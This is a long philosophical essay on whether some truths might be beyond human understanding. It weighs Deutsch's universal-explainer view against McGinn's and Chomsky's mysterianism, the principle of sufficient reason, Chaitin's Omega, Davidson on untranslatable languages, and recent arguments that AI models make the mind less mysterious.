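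The word "supernatural" makes the step from "no human could explain it" to "it is supernatural" look easier than it is. In everyday use, the word describes gods and ghosts, which can override the laws of nature. Deutsch uses it for anything that has no explanation. Something that aliens could explain by the laws of nature, but humans couldn't, would not be supernatural in either sense. It would be natural but beyond human understanding, as McGinn believes consciousness is.

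### Whatever the laws of nature do not forbid

Deutsch has a more general argument that he could use here, and he calls its conclusion the "momentous dichotomy". He argues that any physical transformation someone might want to bring about, in a given time and with given resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge", in the wording that the writer Nat Eliason copied into his notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*.

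In his interview with Deutsch, Harris gives a short proof, which Deutsch accepts. Suppose no law forbids some transformation, but nobody could ever bring it about, however much they knew. Then everyone's failure would itself be a regularity in nature, and regularities have explanations in terms of the laws of nature. So some law would forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption.

Harris worries that this is only a clever tautology, like the ontological argument for the existence of God. That argument, which goes back to Anselm and Descartes, starts with the idea of the most perfect possible being. A being that exists is more perfect than one that doesn't, so the most perfect possible being must exist. Harris points out that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the most perfect possible chocolate mousse. He also offers a counterexample in which two skilled surgeons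 are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, and no law of nature forbids the operation. But they can't perform it, because they have no instruments and everything on the island is as soft as cheese.

Deutsch replies that the laws do forbid it under those conditions, because no knowledge on the island could turn the materials there into surgical instruments. Nobody can get to the nearest star within a year either, since it is over four light years away and nothing travels faster than light. But if people could *never* leave the solar system, there would have to be some constant of nature, say 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, beyond which nobody could go. Deutsch accepts that there may be laws we haven't discovered, but he compares asking how we know there isn't one like this to creationists asking how we know that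 the Earth didn't begin 6,000 years ago, when no evidence could distinguish that theory from one that said 7,000.

He says that the ontological argument tacitly assumes that perfection entails existence, whereas his own argument is explanatory. He argues that if the dichotomy were false, something bad would follow, such as a universe under supernatural control, but he admits that this does not prove the dichotomy true.

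His reply deals with the comparison, but it also makes the dichotomy too weak to use against Rees. Learning a theory changes the brain, so it is a physical transformation. The dichotomy then implies that either the laws of nature forbid a human brain to understand the theory, or a human brain can understand it given the right knowledge. Rees can choose the first option and say that the laws of nature, together with the way human brains work, rule out understanding the theory just as they rule out a scalpel made of cheese.

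Deutsch could ask which law limits what a human brain can learn. Nobody has found one, and the universality of computation is a good reason to think that no limit on computing would have this effect. This counts somewhat against Rees. But a limit on what a brain can learn is a less arbitrary idea than an invisible wall around the solar system, because every other animal seems to be limited in what it can learn.

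The words "given the right knowledge" also leave open who could have that knowledge. The dichotomy could hold even in a universe where only aliens could create some of it. Deutsch's argument requires that people can create all of it, so it again depends on the claim that they are universal explainers.

### A rule for inquirers or a fact about the world?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a very similar case in an 1898 lecture. He wanted the maxim "Do not block the way of inquiry" on every wall of the city of philosophy. He thought philosophers often broke it by saying that people could never know some particular thing, as Auguste Comte had said about what the stars are made of.

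Peirce also thought that philosophers blocked inquiry when they called something ultimately inexplicable. He argued that we can be justified in believing in something we can't observe only because it would explain what we do observe. But calling a fact inexplicable doesn't explain it, so nobody could ever be justified in concluding that a fact is inexplicable. Deutsch says something similar about wizards.

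But this argument is about what people may conclude, and some things may still be beyond explanation. If you have lost your keys and badly want them back, you should keep searching the house, because giving up guarantees that you won't find them. But they may not be in the house. Similarly, scientists should never stop looking for explanations, even if some things were beyond us, since we would have no way of knowing which. Rees says only that we *may* fail, which is no reason to stop looking, so he can follow Peirce's rule as well as Deutsch can.

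Deutsch claims that the world really is explicable throughout, not just that assuming so is good advice. His best argument is that the advice has worked astonishingly well since the seventeenth century, and that the obvious explanation is that the assumption is true. Some philosophers go further and say that science already takes it for granted. When scientists prefer a theory because it explains more, they seem to assume that true things have explanations, and these philosophers doubt that the preference could be justified if only some true things did. *Reasoning Without the Principle of Sufficient Reason* argues that this defence fails, even if nobody can say where the explicable truths end. That seems right. An angler can sensibly cast a line into an unfamiliar lake because most lakes have fish, without believing that all of them do. The successes of science are also a biased sample, because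 they come from the questions that people managed to answer.

*Constructor theory* (2013) proposes to restate all of fundamental physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. Deutsch hopes this will let him express testability, which most people regard as a methodological requirement for theories, as a law of physics. If he could do the same for explicability, a more ambitious way to turn method into fact, physicists could try to refute his claim. But the law would have to mention humans or explainers in general, and it would be strange for a law of physics to single out humans.

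### Must natural things have explanations?

Deutsch says that something with no explanation at all, for aliens or anyone else, would be supernatural. Philosophers have argued for centuries over a closely related claim, the *principle of sufficient reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) defines it as the principle that everything must have a reason, cause or ground. If the principle is true, there are no *brute facts*, which are facts that are true for no reason.

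The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the principle of sufficient reason famous, but few philosophers have supported it since David Hume and Immanuel Kant attacked it in the eighteenth century. Michael Della Rocca of Yale, who calls himself a "shameless rationalist", is one of the few. He published a new defence of it in 2010 and restates it in *Adventures in Rationalism*. He begins with what he calls *explicability arguments*, in which someone rejects a possibility purely because nothing would explain it.

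His first example comes from Archimedes. If equal weights hang from the two ends of a perfectly symmetrical balance, it will stay level, because there is no reason for one side to go down rather than the other. In another example, a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, surgeons cut a person's brain in half and put each half into a new body, and both of the people who wake up have all the original person's memories and character. Parfit concluded that the original person is not identical with either of them, since it would be arbitrary to choose one.

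Most people find these arguments convincing. Della Rocca then asks why, if it is fair to demand a reason why a balance tips, it isn't also fair to demand a reason why any existing thing exists. Accepting that demand means accepting the principle of sufficient reason. Those who refuse it have to say where explicability arguments stop being good ones. If they draw the line arbitrarily, its position is itself a brute fact, so they have assumed that there are brute facts, which is the point in dispute.

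This argument is ingenious, but it has flaws. *Are There Ungrounded Truths?* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, notes that the argument is invalid without the extra premise that a view can be true only if someone can defend it without begging the question. There might be a line even if nobody can find it. The handout also raises the objection that the first examples involve symmetry. Whatever would make Parfit's patient identical with one of the survivors would also make him identical with the other, which gives us a reason to reject both identity claims. Nothing like this applies to the question of why there are any balances or patients.

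Physics may supply an example of something that has no explanation but isn't supernatural. Half the atoms in any large sample of carbon-14 decay within about 5,700 years, but one of two identical atoms may decay tomorrow while the other lasts another ten thousand years. On many physicists' understanding of quantum theory, nothing explains this difference, yet they don't consider it supernatural.

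Deutsch has a better answer than most people to the question of why an atom decays when it does, because he believes in parallel universes. On that view, each atom decays at every possible time, in different universes, and there is no further fact about why it decayed at one time rather than another. However, in the passages Eliason copied out, Deutsch himself calls this a "decidedly minority view among physicists". It would be awkward if people had to accept it before they could reject the Persephone myth.

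Deutsch doesn't have to go that far. His remark about magic is about denying that a *regularity* has an explanation, and the decay of a single atom isn't a regularity. The half-life of 5,700 years is one, and quantum theory can explain it. Peirce made the same distinction in an 1891 essay. A coin that comes up sometimes heads and sometimes tails needs no particular explanation, but if it comes up heads every time, we want to know why.

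*Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit*, another defence of the principle, lends this some support by arguing from the predictability of the world. If things could happen for no reason at all, nothing would make it unlikely for them to do so constantly, yet bricks do not appear from nothing. This is a decent reason to think that events obey laws, but not that the laws themselves have reasons.

Physicists explain laws by deeper laws, and it is unclear where this ends. In *Why anything?* (1998), Parfit holds that any hierarchy of explanations must stop at some highest principle, which would be a brute regularity because nothing higher could explain it. Deutsch can reply that the explanations never end. According to the seminar handout, the philosopher Ross Cameron looked in a paper for a proof that such endless chains are impossible and found none of the usual arguments convincing. So Deutsch's position is at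 least coherent, though nobody knows whether explanations in physics go on forever.

Philosophers still debate the principle. In *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2023), Della Rocca revived an old argument of Leibniz's. *No Easy Road To PSR* (2024) replies that one of the argument's crucial premises is false.

### Could anything have been different?

Perhaps the most damaging objection to the principle of sufficient reason is that it appears to make everything necessary. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen put it forward in 1983, and Pruss (2009), in *Modal Fatalism*, calls it influential and elegant. It goes roughly like this:

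1. Some truths could have been false. Della Rocca wore a white shirt to give a talk, for example, but he might have worn a blue one. Join all such truths together into one enormous truth, C.
2. C could have been false, because any part of it could have been.
3. By the principle, C has a reason. Call it R.
4. If R could not have been false, and R guarantees C, then C could not have been false either. That contradicts step 2.
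5. If R could have been false, then R is one of the truths that make up C. So in explaining C it also explains itself, and nothing that could have been false does that.
6. So C has no reason, and the principle is false, unless there were never any truths that could have been false in the first place.

Della Rocca would sooner accept that nothing could have been different than give up the principle. Other defenders have tried to avoid that choice. They might deny that a reason has to guarantee what it explains. Smoking explains a man's lung cancer, although most smokers never get it. Or they might say that C has many reasons instead of one. If you know why each of five guests came to a party, you don't need a further reason why those five people are there.

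A more technical reply is that C does not exist. *The Principle of Sufficient Reason Defended* (2016) argues for this from Georg Cantor's theorem that any collection has more possible selections than members. With three truths, there are eight ways to choose some, all or none of them. If there were a collection of all the truths that could have been false, joining the truths in each selection would give a different truth that could also have been false. The collection would then need at least as many members as selections, which is impossible. *The Paradox of Sufficient Reason* (2016) also finds that van Inwagen's result can be read as showing that there are too many such truths to combine.

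Deutsch can't follow Della Rocca here. He tells Harris that knowledge is information that could have been otherwise, and his dichotomy separates what never happens because a law forbids it from what never happens because nobody learned how. If nothing could have been different, it is hard to see what this distinction would mean. His safest course is again to claim only that regularities have explanations. C is a gigantic list, not a regularity, so van Inwagen's argument doesn't apply to that claim. But then he has to allow that some ordinary facts, about shirts and atoms, may have no full explanation without being supernatural.

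### Facts with no account shorter than themselves

Leibniz helps clarify what counts as a regularity. In section 6 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he imagines someone jotting dots on a sheet of paper at random. He says that some curve with a single formula will always pass through all the dots in the order they were made.

Suppose three dots stand one, two and three centimetres from the left edge, at heights of 3, 7 and 5. The formula −3*x*² + 13*x* − 7 gives exactly those heights when *x* is 1, 2 and 3. But it uses three numbers to describe three dots, so we have learned nothing from it. A fourth dot would almost certainly miss the curve, and we would need a new formula with four numbers. Leibniz argued that every possible world follows some rule, so a world is orderly only if its rule is simple compared with what it covers. He wrote that whatever follows a very complicated rule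 passes for irregular.

In the 1960s several mathematicians made this idea exact, among them Gregory Chaitin, then a teenager in New York. They measured how complicated a string of digits is by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Take three strings, each a million digits long, which begin as follows:

| First 24 digits | Where they come from | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|
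| 010101010101010101010101 | Repeating 01 | A line: print "01" 500,000 times |
| 110010010000111111011010 | The number pi, in binary | A few lines that calculate pi |
| 100111010001011011000101 | Tossing a coin | Almost certainly about a million digits: print the string itself |

The repeating string is highly compressible. So is pi, although its digits look random. The coin tosses are almost certainly incompressible, because the only way to describe them is to list them.

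Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only six shorter strings (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11), so the eight can't all have a shorter description of their own. The same is true at every length, and fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

Chaitin later found a number with this property in pure mathematics, where the digits don't come from coin tosses. He called it Omega. It is the probability that a universal computer will eventually stop when given a program whose digits are chosen by tossing a coin. Each program that stops adds to Omega the chance of tossing exactly its digits, which is 1/2 for a program with one digit, 1/4 for two, and 1/8 for three. If the only programs that stopped were 0 and 110, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. A real universal computer has infinitely many programs that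 stop, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs do.

Anyone who knew the first thousand binary digits of Omega could work out whether any program of up to a thousand digits ever stops. They would run all possible programs in turns, adding each one's share when it stopped, until the total reached the digits they knew. Any program of that length still running would never stop, because its share would make the total too big. Chaitin used this argument to show that no program much shorter than a thousand digits could print those thousand digits. Mathematicians also can't prove the values of more than a limited number of Omega's digits from any fixed set of axioms. Chaitin likes to say that the digits are true for no reason, or at least for no reason simpler than themselves.

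It is not supernatural that some far-off digit of Omega is a 1, since Omega's precise definition determines that digit. If Deutsch means that *every* fact without an explanation is supernatural, Omega is a counterexample.

But Deutsch has good replies. Omega doesn't support Rees's argument, because a superhuman computer couldn't work out the digits either. Mathematicians also know from Chaitin's proof why nobody can. And the digits have no pattern that would need explaining. Deutsch could add that explaining something is different from compressing it. A geologist can explain how the sea carves a coastline without having a short formula for every bay. On this more careful version of his claim, only a pattern with no explanation would be supernatural, which is much easier to believe. The no-coincidence conjecture applies a similar idea to mathematics.

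But some strings fall between pi and the coin tosses. A string might be a trillion digits long and have a shortest program of a billion digits. It would be highly compressible, and so have a lot of pattern, but people would see only noise. If the shortest adequate account of a law of nature, or of a mind, were like that program and didn't break up into parts that a person could grasp one at a time, we could store the account, copy it and check its predictions, and still not understand it. A larger mind might understand it at a glance.

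A law of that kind would have an explanation, so it wouldn't be brute. Deutsch could therefore be right that whatever lacks an explanation is supernatural and still not have ruled out such a law. Even the strongest form of the principle of sufficient reason wouldn't rule it out. In the passage from the *Monadology* that Della Rocca quotes, Leibniz says that nothing is true without a sufficient reason, but adds that "most of the time these reasons cannot be known to us". Deutsch therefore needs to defend his first premise, that whatever no human could explain has no explanation. Neither the Persephone example nor the dichotomy supports it, and he can defend it only by showing that people are universal explainers.

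## What reasons are there to think that some ideas are closed to human minds?

Deutsch's argument depends on people being universal explainers, and the mysterians think biology gives us good reason to doubt this. Their central idea is *cognitive closure*. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, McGinn calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. Rats are closed to some things monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to some things people can grasp.

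McGinn can reject the supernatural as firmly as Deutsch does, because closure is a fact about the mind and not about the thing it fails to grasp. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) calls his position *transcendental naturalism*. He holds that everything in the world is natural but that some of it is beyond what a given kind of mind can know.

In the same book McGinn asks us to imagine intelligent beings who can't help thinking of objects as solid all the way through. They understand the gap between two stones but can't conceive of a gap inside a stone, so they find it deeply puzzling that anyone can divide or compress an object. Some simple atomic theory would explain it, but they couldn't understand the explanation and would probably treat the question as a profound philosophical one. He thinks we are in the same position with consciousness, free will, the self and several other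 subjects on which philosophers have made little progress.

The parable illustrates what closure would be like but gives no reason to think that humans are closed to anything. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, distinguishes two ways of arguing that they are. Chomsky and Fodor start from the nature of the mind, and McGinn from particular problems.

### Arguments from the nature of minds

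The American linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. The mechanism of heredity was a problem in this sense even before anyone knew about DNA. Chomsky thinks that people can do science because they are born with a "science-forming faculty", similar to the faculty for language. On his theory, children learn to speak so quickly because they have built-in expectations about what a grammar will be like. The same expectations would make it hard for them to learn a language with a very different kind of grammar. Likewise, a faculty that guides people towards some theories will guide them away from others, and alien scientists with a different faculty might find theories that we never could. Chomsky calls the existence of such limits a truism.

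But the comparison with language suggests a weaker conclusion. McGinn distinguishes between bias, which makes something hard for a mind, and closure, which makes it impossible. He allows that people could laboriously learn a language that didn't suit their language faculty, by using their general ability to form theories. If science is like grammar, some theories should come to us very slowly, but we could still reach them. McGinn replies that all our faculties might be wrong for a particular job, like a Swiss army knife with no suitable blade. This may be so, but he hasn't shown that it is, and the philosopher Diana Pérez also finds his arguments from the mind's division into separate faculties inconclusive.

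The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument that would also apply to aliens and machines. He wrote in 1983 that any mind must have some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, don't learn or believe anything. He found it hard to see how a mind could have a structure that didn't limit what it could believe. He concluded that there are bound to be thoughts that we are "unequipped to think".

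Vlerick accepts that our biology constrains *how* we represent the world, but denies that any part of the world must therefore be closed to us, because people can often represent the same thing in several ways. Boudry and colleagues give an example from quantum mechanics. Physicists usually describe a quantum system with a state vector, but they can also use a Wigner function, which resembles an ordinary table of probabilities except that some of the numbers can be negative. Both give the same predictions. If human brains couldn't have handled state vectors, physicists might still have learned the same facts from Wigner functions. Aliens could likewise use a third method that no human could follow, and still know nothing about atoms that we don't.

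Fodor's argument therefore doesn't prove closure but, as Vlerick says, it leaves closure possible. Some part of the world might have only one adequate description, and we might be unable to use it. Fodor also needs to explain why a mind's structure must limit it in this way, since even a machine with a very simple and rigid structure can be a universal computer.

Pinker argued from natural selection in 1997. Evolution produces traits that are good enough, without wasting resources, and our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children. If the mind is a set of organs that evolved in this way, he asked, "why should we ever have expected it to comprehend all mysteries"? McGinn agrees in a later blog post, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, saying that our genes won't "buy a Rolls-Royce if a VW will do" and that omniscience would take too many resources.

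But we understand calculus and electrons, which our ancestors had no use for either. McGinn replies in a footnote that people can know such things because the knowledge is a by-product of abilities that were useful. But then the resources a brain needs can't tell us which ideas are closed to us, since our grasp of any idea might be a by-product too, and McGinn accepts that we have to look at each case separately. Boudry and colleagues also describe an optimistic argument from evolution, that a brain whose owner's survival depends on understanding the world should find the world intelligible. This argument is no better, because an animal can survive without understanding things that can't feed or kill it.

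### Why McGinn thinks consciousness is closed to us

McGinn does look at a particular case, which is how consciousness arises from the brain. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, and calls this property P. In the 1989 paper, he argues that people have only two ways of looking for P, and that neither can lead to it:

1. They can look inwards. But introspection reveals only pains, colours and other experiences, and nothing about how these depend on neurons.
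2. They can study the brain. But the senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain why anyone feels anything. Nor can scientists reach P by inference, because they form new concepts by extending what they perceive, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. To explain what they observe in a brain, they need only more physical properties of the same general sort.

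McGinn also has an argument about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. He thinks we can't form a concept of what this is like for the bat, just as someone born blind can't form the concept of seeing red. A complete theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to use the concept we lack, so we couldn't understand the theory even if we could explain our own consciousness.

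McGinn adds that much larger frontal lobes wouldn't help our descendants, as long as they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. If he is right, Deutsch is wrong to think that another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory.

By 1993 McGinn had a more general diagnosis, the CALM ("combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings") conjecture. He proposed that people make sense of something by breaking it into basic elements and finding laws for how these combine and change. Physicists do this with particles, linguists with words, and geometers with lines and planes. McGinn suspects that nobody can explain a conscious state as a combination of parts of the brain in this way, and that this is why consciousness baffles us.

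Quantum physics is a problem for the conjecture. In an endnote to the 1993 book, McGinn says that quantum physics is puzzling because it doesn't fit the CALM pattern, and that Newton may have found his own force of gravity uncomfortably occult for a similar reason. But physicists discovered both theories, and both work extremely well. So the lack of a CALM account may make a theory puzzling without preventing people from discovering it. Vlerick objects that statistical sciences such as economics, epidemiology and climate science don't seem to fit the pattern either. Climate science is a doubtful example, though, because climate models divide the air into boxes and apply physical laws to each, which fits the CALM pattern closely.

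McGinn's account of how people form concepts has the same weakness. A state vector is not a small version of anything people have seen. Physicists got it from mathematics, and McGinn says that mathematical concepts don't seem tied to perception or introspection. He uses this to imagine a godlike mind that understands consciousness by pure reasoning. But humans already have mathematics and routinely combine it with observation. McGinn would have to show that they could never understand consciousness this way.

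The argument about bats is harder to answer, because people seem unlikely to learn what it is like to be a bat from any amount of mathematics. They might learn it from an implant that let them navigate by echoes. A theory of an experience also may not have to convey the experience. A colour-blind scientist can explain a great deal about how other people see red, and McGinn would say that she has explained everything except what it is like. Nobody yet knows what an explanation of consciousness would have to include, so nobody can say whether she is missing part of the explanation or just an experience.

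### Having a theory and being at home with it

Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn of conflating two claims. He says that the correct theory of mind and brain is inaccessible to us, which would mean that people lack representational access to it. But some of his evidence is only that people feel confused when they think about the subject, that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". This suggests at most that they would lack imaginative understanding of the theory if they had it. Vlerick and Boudry make the same complaint in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

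People can understand things they cannot easily imagine, such as the tesseract. Nobody can imagine curved space-time as easily as an apple falling from a tree, but physicists have an accurate theory of it, without which satellite navigation would not work.

The distinction also creates a dilemma for mysterians over whether humans are closed to quantum mechanics. If they are, then people can have an extremely accurate theory of something they are closed to, and they might get one of consciousness too. If they aren't, then bewilderment is poor evidence of closure, since quantum mechanics bewilders almost everyone. McGinn can avoid this dilemma only by relying on arguments that don't appeal to bewilderment, such as the one about bats.

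Deutsch can't simply use this reply, because he wants explanations, and someone with an accurate theory might still lack an explanation, as the conjurer's audience does.

It therefore helps him that imaginative understanding can grow. Boudry and colleagues describe how students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics and calculating even trivial results with care. Experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why, and know roughly what to expect before doing the full calculation. Metaphors help, and people can build one on another. Newton explained planetary orbits by describing a cannonball fired from the top of a mountain. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could explain the atom as a tiny solar system. Students later learn where this picture of the atom fails, but by then it has helped them reach the next idea.

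This is a large part of why Boudry and colleagues expect a swamp of diminishing returns rather than a wall. But they don't promise that people will get across it. They allow that some future theories may make sense to only a few people, and eventually to nobody. If that happened, people would have theories they could no longer think with, which is close to what Rees predicted.

### What the alien anthropologists got wrong

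Boudry and colleagues also tell a story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report on the prospects of our species. The mysterians among them point out that humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds. They conclude that evolution has fitted human brains to these conditions, so humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum wave functions unless their biology changes.

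Human biology has changed very little since then, and physicists now work with both. The aliens went wrong by considering only what an unaided brain could do. It would be the same mistake to say that humans could never detect X-rays because human eyes can't see them. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) sorts the aids the aliens overlooked into three groups: other people, tools of thought such as logic and mathematics, and physical devices.

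The story about the aliens is a good answer to Pinker and to Rees's remark about the savannah. It is much weaker evidence that people have no limits, because anyone who makes up such a story has to choose something that people later discovered. If the aliens had written the same report about chimpanzees, it would still be correct today.

### A threshold or a higher ceiling?

Mysterians say that a great many things are closed to every other species, and that we are just another species. Boudry and colleagues reply that we may differ from other animals as a universal computer differs from an adding machine. The computer is descended from the adding machine but is a different kind of machine. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they acquired language and the other tools that extend thought, and after that nothing was closed to them.

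One reason to take this seriously, given by Vlerick, is that language lets people think about their own thoughts. Babies a few months old already expect solid objects to follow unbroken paths and not to pass through each other, and they look for longer when an experimenter makes an object seem to do otherwise. Adults have the same intuitions, but they can also put them into words, doubt them, and develop theories in which they are false. As far as anyone knows, no other animal can do this. So the limits of other animals are rather weak evidence about ours, because we differ from them in the way that seems to matter.

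But people might have passed a threshold and still be unable to reach some ideas. Vlerick compares the ideas we can reach to the positions that players can reach in chess, and says that with all our tools the number of possible ideas is infinite. An infinite number of ideas can still leave some out. A bishop that starts on a white square of an endless board could visit infinitely many squares and never land on a black one, because it can only move diagonally. Boudry and colleagues stress that people can combine their mental tools in endlessly many ways, but this shows only that we won't run out of new ideas.

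A defender of the threshold should say that people, unlike bishops, can invent new moves. One of the imaginary species that McGinn mentions can't form the concept of a negative number. Many European mathematicians thought negative numbers absurd until a few centuries ago, and now children learn about them at school. Mathematicians have invented new concepts so often that it would be rash to name a concept and declare it out of reach. Even so, all these inventions came from one kind of mind, and there may be concepts that it would never think of. Our ancestors seem to have crossed a threshold that no other living species has crossed, but it is only a guess that there are no more thresholds.

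### Who has to prove what?

Boudry and colleagues say the burden of proof is on the mysterians. For every supposed mystery, mysterians should demonstrate that no possible combination of mind extensions, including ones not yet invented, would bring us any closer to a solution.

This demand can sometimes be met. Physicists can rule out every perpetual motion machine without examining each design, because all of them would violate the conservation of energy. Mysterians would need a similar law about human concepts, and the CALM conjecture looks like an attempt to find one. But the conjecture isn't nearly well enough established, so anyone who says that people will *never* understand consciousness, as McGinn did in 2000, hasn't met the demand. Boudry and colleagues point out that McGinn would have to know a lot about consciousness to be sure that human minds aren't suited to understanding it,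 and by his own account nobody can know that much.

The demand is unfair to someone who says only that people *may* be closed to some ideas. In the 1993 book, McGinn asks readers only to respect his hypothesis, not to believe it, and Rees makes no stronger claim.

Optimists who say that *nothing* is closed to us also bear a burden of proof. They must show that for every question that has an answer, some combination of tools would let people understand it. Deutsch takes this position, so the burden applies to him. Boudry and colleagues claim only that it is too early for pessimism, and they concede that nobody can completely rule out an abrupt end to human inquiry.

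The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that mysterians undermine themselves whenever they give an example. In a passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, he wrote that as soon as mysterians frame a question they say people will never answer, they start the inquiry that might prove them wrong. This is a good reason to be wary when a philosopher calls a particular question unanswerable.

But a mind that can start an inquiry may not be able to finish it. In the 1989 paper, McGinn describes a mind whose ideas can only be copies of what it has perceived. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of an atom. He also suggests in his book that chimpanzees, who understand a good deal about each other's behaviour, might one day evolve enough self-reflection to find their own concepts puzzling. We wouldn't expect them to be able to solve the puzzle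 just because they had noticed it.

A mysterian could avoid claiming too much by refusing to say why consciousness baffles us. Boudry and colleagues find this position in a 2003 paper by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. It is more cautious than McGinn's because it doesn't require a theory of the mismatch between the mind and the problem. But Boudry and colleagues call it more radical as well as more consistent, because it leaves people ignorant even of why they are ignorant. It also offers nothing to test. Kriegel is an unlikely supporter of mysterianism, though, since *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a reply to him, describes him as arguing directly against McGinn's view.

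### Have AI models made the mind less mysterious?

Machines can now do both of the things that Chomsky and Fodor thought might always defy explanation. Sripada (2026) argues in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* that this changes the debate. Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, published the essay on 10 August.

Chomsky's mystery was how people say things that are new, unprompted and yet appropriate. If you passed a clown juggling iPhones, you would have something to say about it, but no simple list of rules could have produced your remark. Descartes thought in 1637 that no machine could ever reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. In a 2006 book, Chomsky wrote that we were no closer than Descartes had been to understanding how people do this, and that the question might always be beyond science. Fodor's mystery was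 general reasoning. When people weigh evidence or draw an analogy, anything they know might be relevant, so he thought general reasoning had no separate parts for scientists to study.

Large language models now talk fluently about almost anything and reason well across many subjects. Sripada admits that people can build something without understanding it. But researchers can inspect a working model, retrain it, deliberately damage parts of it and compare it with others. If they could explain how it talks, they would know at least one way a physical system can talk. He thinks it more likely that models and people share some principles, and he made a similar case in the Mindscape podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026).

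Sripada uses "mysterianism" for the bewilderment of people who are sure that the mind is a machine but have little idea how it works. That is ignorance in practice, and even if it ended completely, other things might still be closed to people in principle. But his examples count against inferring that something is closed in principle from the fact that nobody understands it yet. Two distinguished thinkers suspected that science would never explain certain abilities, partly because nobody knew where to begin. Researchers now have a starting point, though they may still fail. Fodor never doubted that the mind was some kind of computer, so he could accept that a machine can reason and still predict that nobody will explain how. Nor do Sripada's examples help explain McGinn's main example, because a model can produce fluent text about pain without anyone learning why pain hurts.

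Sripada also wonders whether people will lose their awe of the human mind once they can see the mechanism. Neuroskeptic (2026) had planned to answer, in the 26 November blog post *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, that only some explanations are deflating. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, seemed to hold a conversation, but it mostly repeated what people typed with small changes. But researchers have found as much complexity inside a modern AI model as its behaviour suggests, and Neuroskeptic expects the same of the human mind. Then an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Neuroskeptic decided that the argument was no longer necessary, because a computer program had filled mathematicians with awe even though there is nothing metaphysically mysterious about it.

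That distinction matters for whether some ideas are closed to human minds, as well as for awe. Anyone can understand ELIZA after reading its rules for a few minutes, but the true explanation of a mind might be more like the billion-digit program, with no simple trick to discover.

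## Could we recognise a mind that we could not understand?

Rees once complained that aliens could be staring us in the face without our recognising them. People normally tell that something has a mind by working out some of what it thinks, so they might well overlook a mind whose thoughts they could not work out. The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that we can't make sense of the idea of a language, or a way of thinking, that nobody could translate into ours. If he is right, Deutsch could drop the supernatural from his argument and simply say that the idea of an intelligence humans cannot understand is incoherent.

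### A language that nobody could translate

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the view that two peoples might have concepts so different that neither could translate the other. He points out that supporters of this view explain the foreign concepts in ordinary English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, claimed that the Native American language Hopi contained a metaphysics too alien to be matched up with English, but he used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences meant.

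A completely alien way of thinking would come with a language that we could not translate at all. Davidson's case that we could never identify one goes roughly like this:

1. To treat a creature's noises as speech, we have to credit it with beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing that it does.
2. We can't credit a creature with beliefs as detailed as that unless we can translate what it says.
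3. So if we could translate none of its noises, we would have no reason to think that they were speech, or that any such beliefs lay behind them.

Someone might try to get round this with a chain of translators. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If one of them told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him. But suppose a Saturnian reads a message from Pluto and tells us that a Plutonian ship will land in the Sahara on Tuesday, and it does. If this kept happening, it would be perverse to doubt that the Plutonians had a language. Davidson could reply, though, that we had translated some Plutonian after all, by way of Saturnian.

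Davidson also argues from the nature of truth. If an alien way of thinking were any good, its sentences would be "largely true but not translatable". The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of the statement translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation. But a Plutonian logician could write a theory of truth for Plutonian in Plutonian, and it would meet Tarski's requirement even though we couldn't read it.

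### Why interpreters have to be charitable

Someone interpreting a language from scratch can at first observe only which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. That depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Different combinations of meaning and belief could therefore fit the same observations, just as different pairs of numbers add up to ten.

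People solve small versions of this problem all the time. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, you will probably decide he uses the word differently. You assume that he believes what you would believe in his place, and use that to work out what he means.

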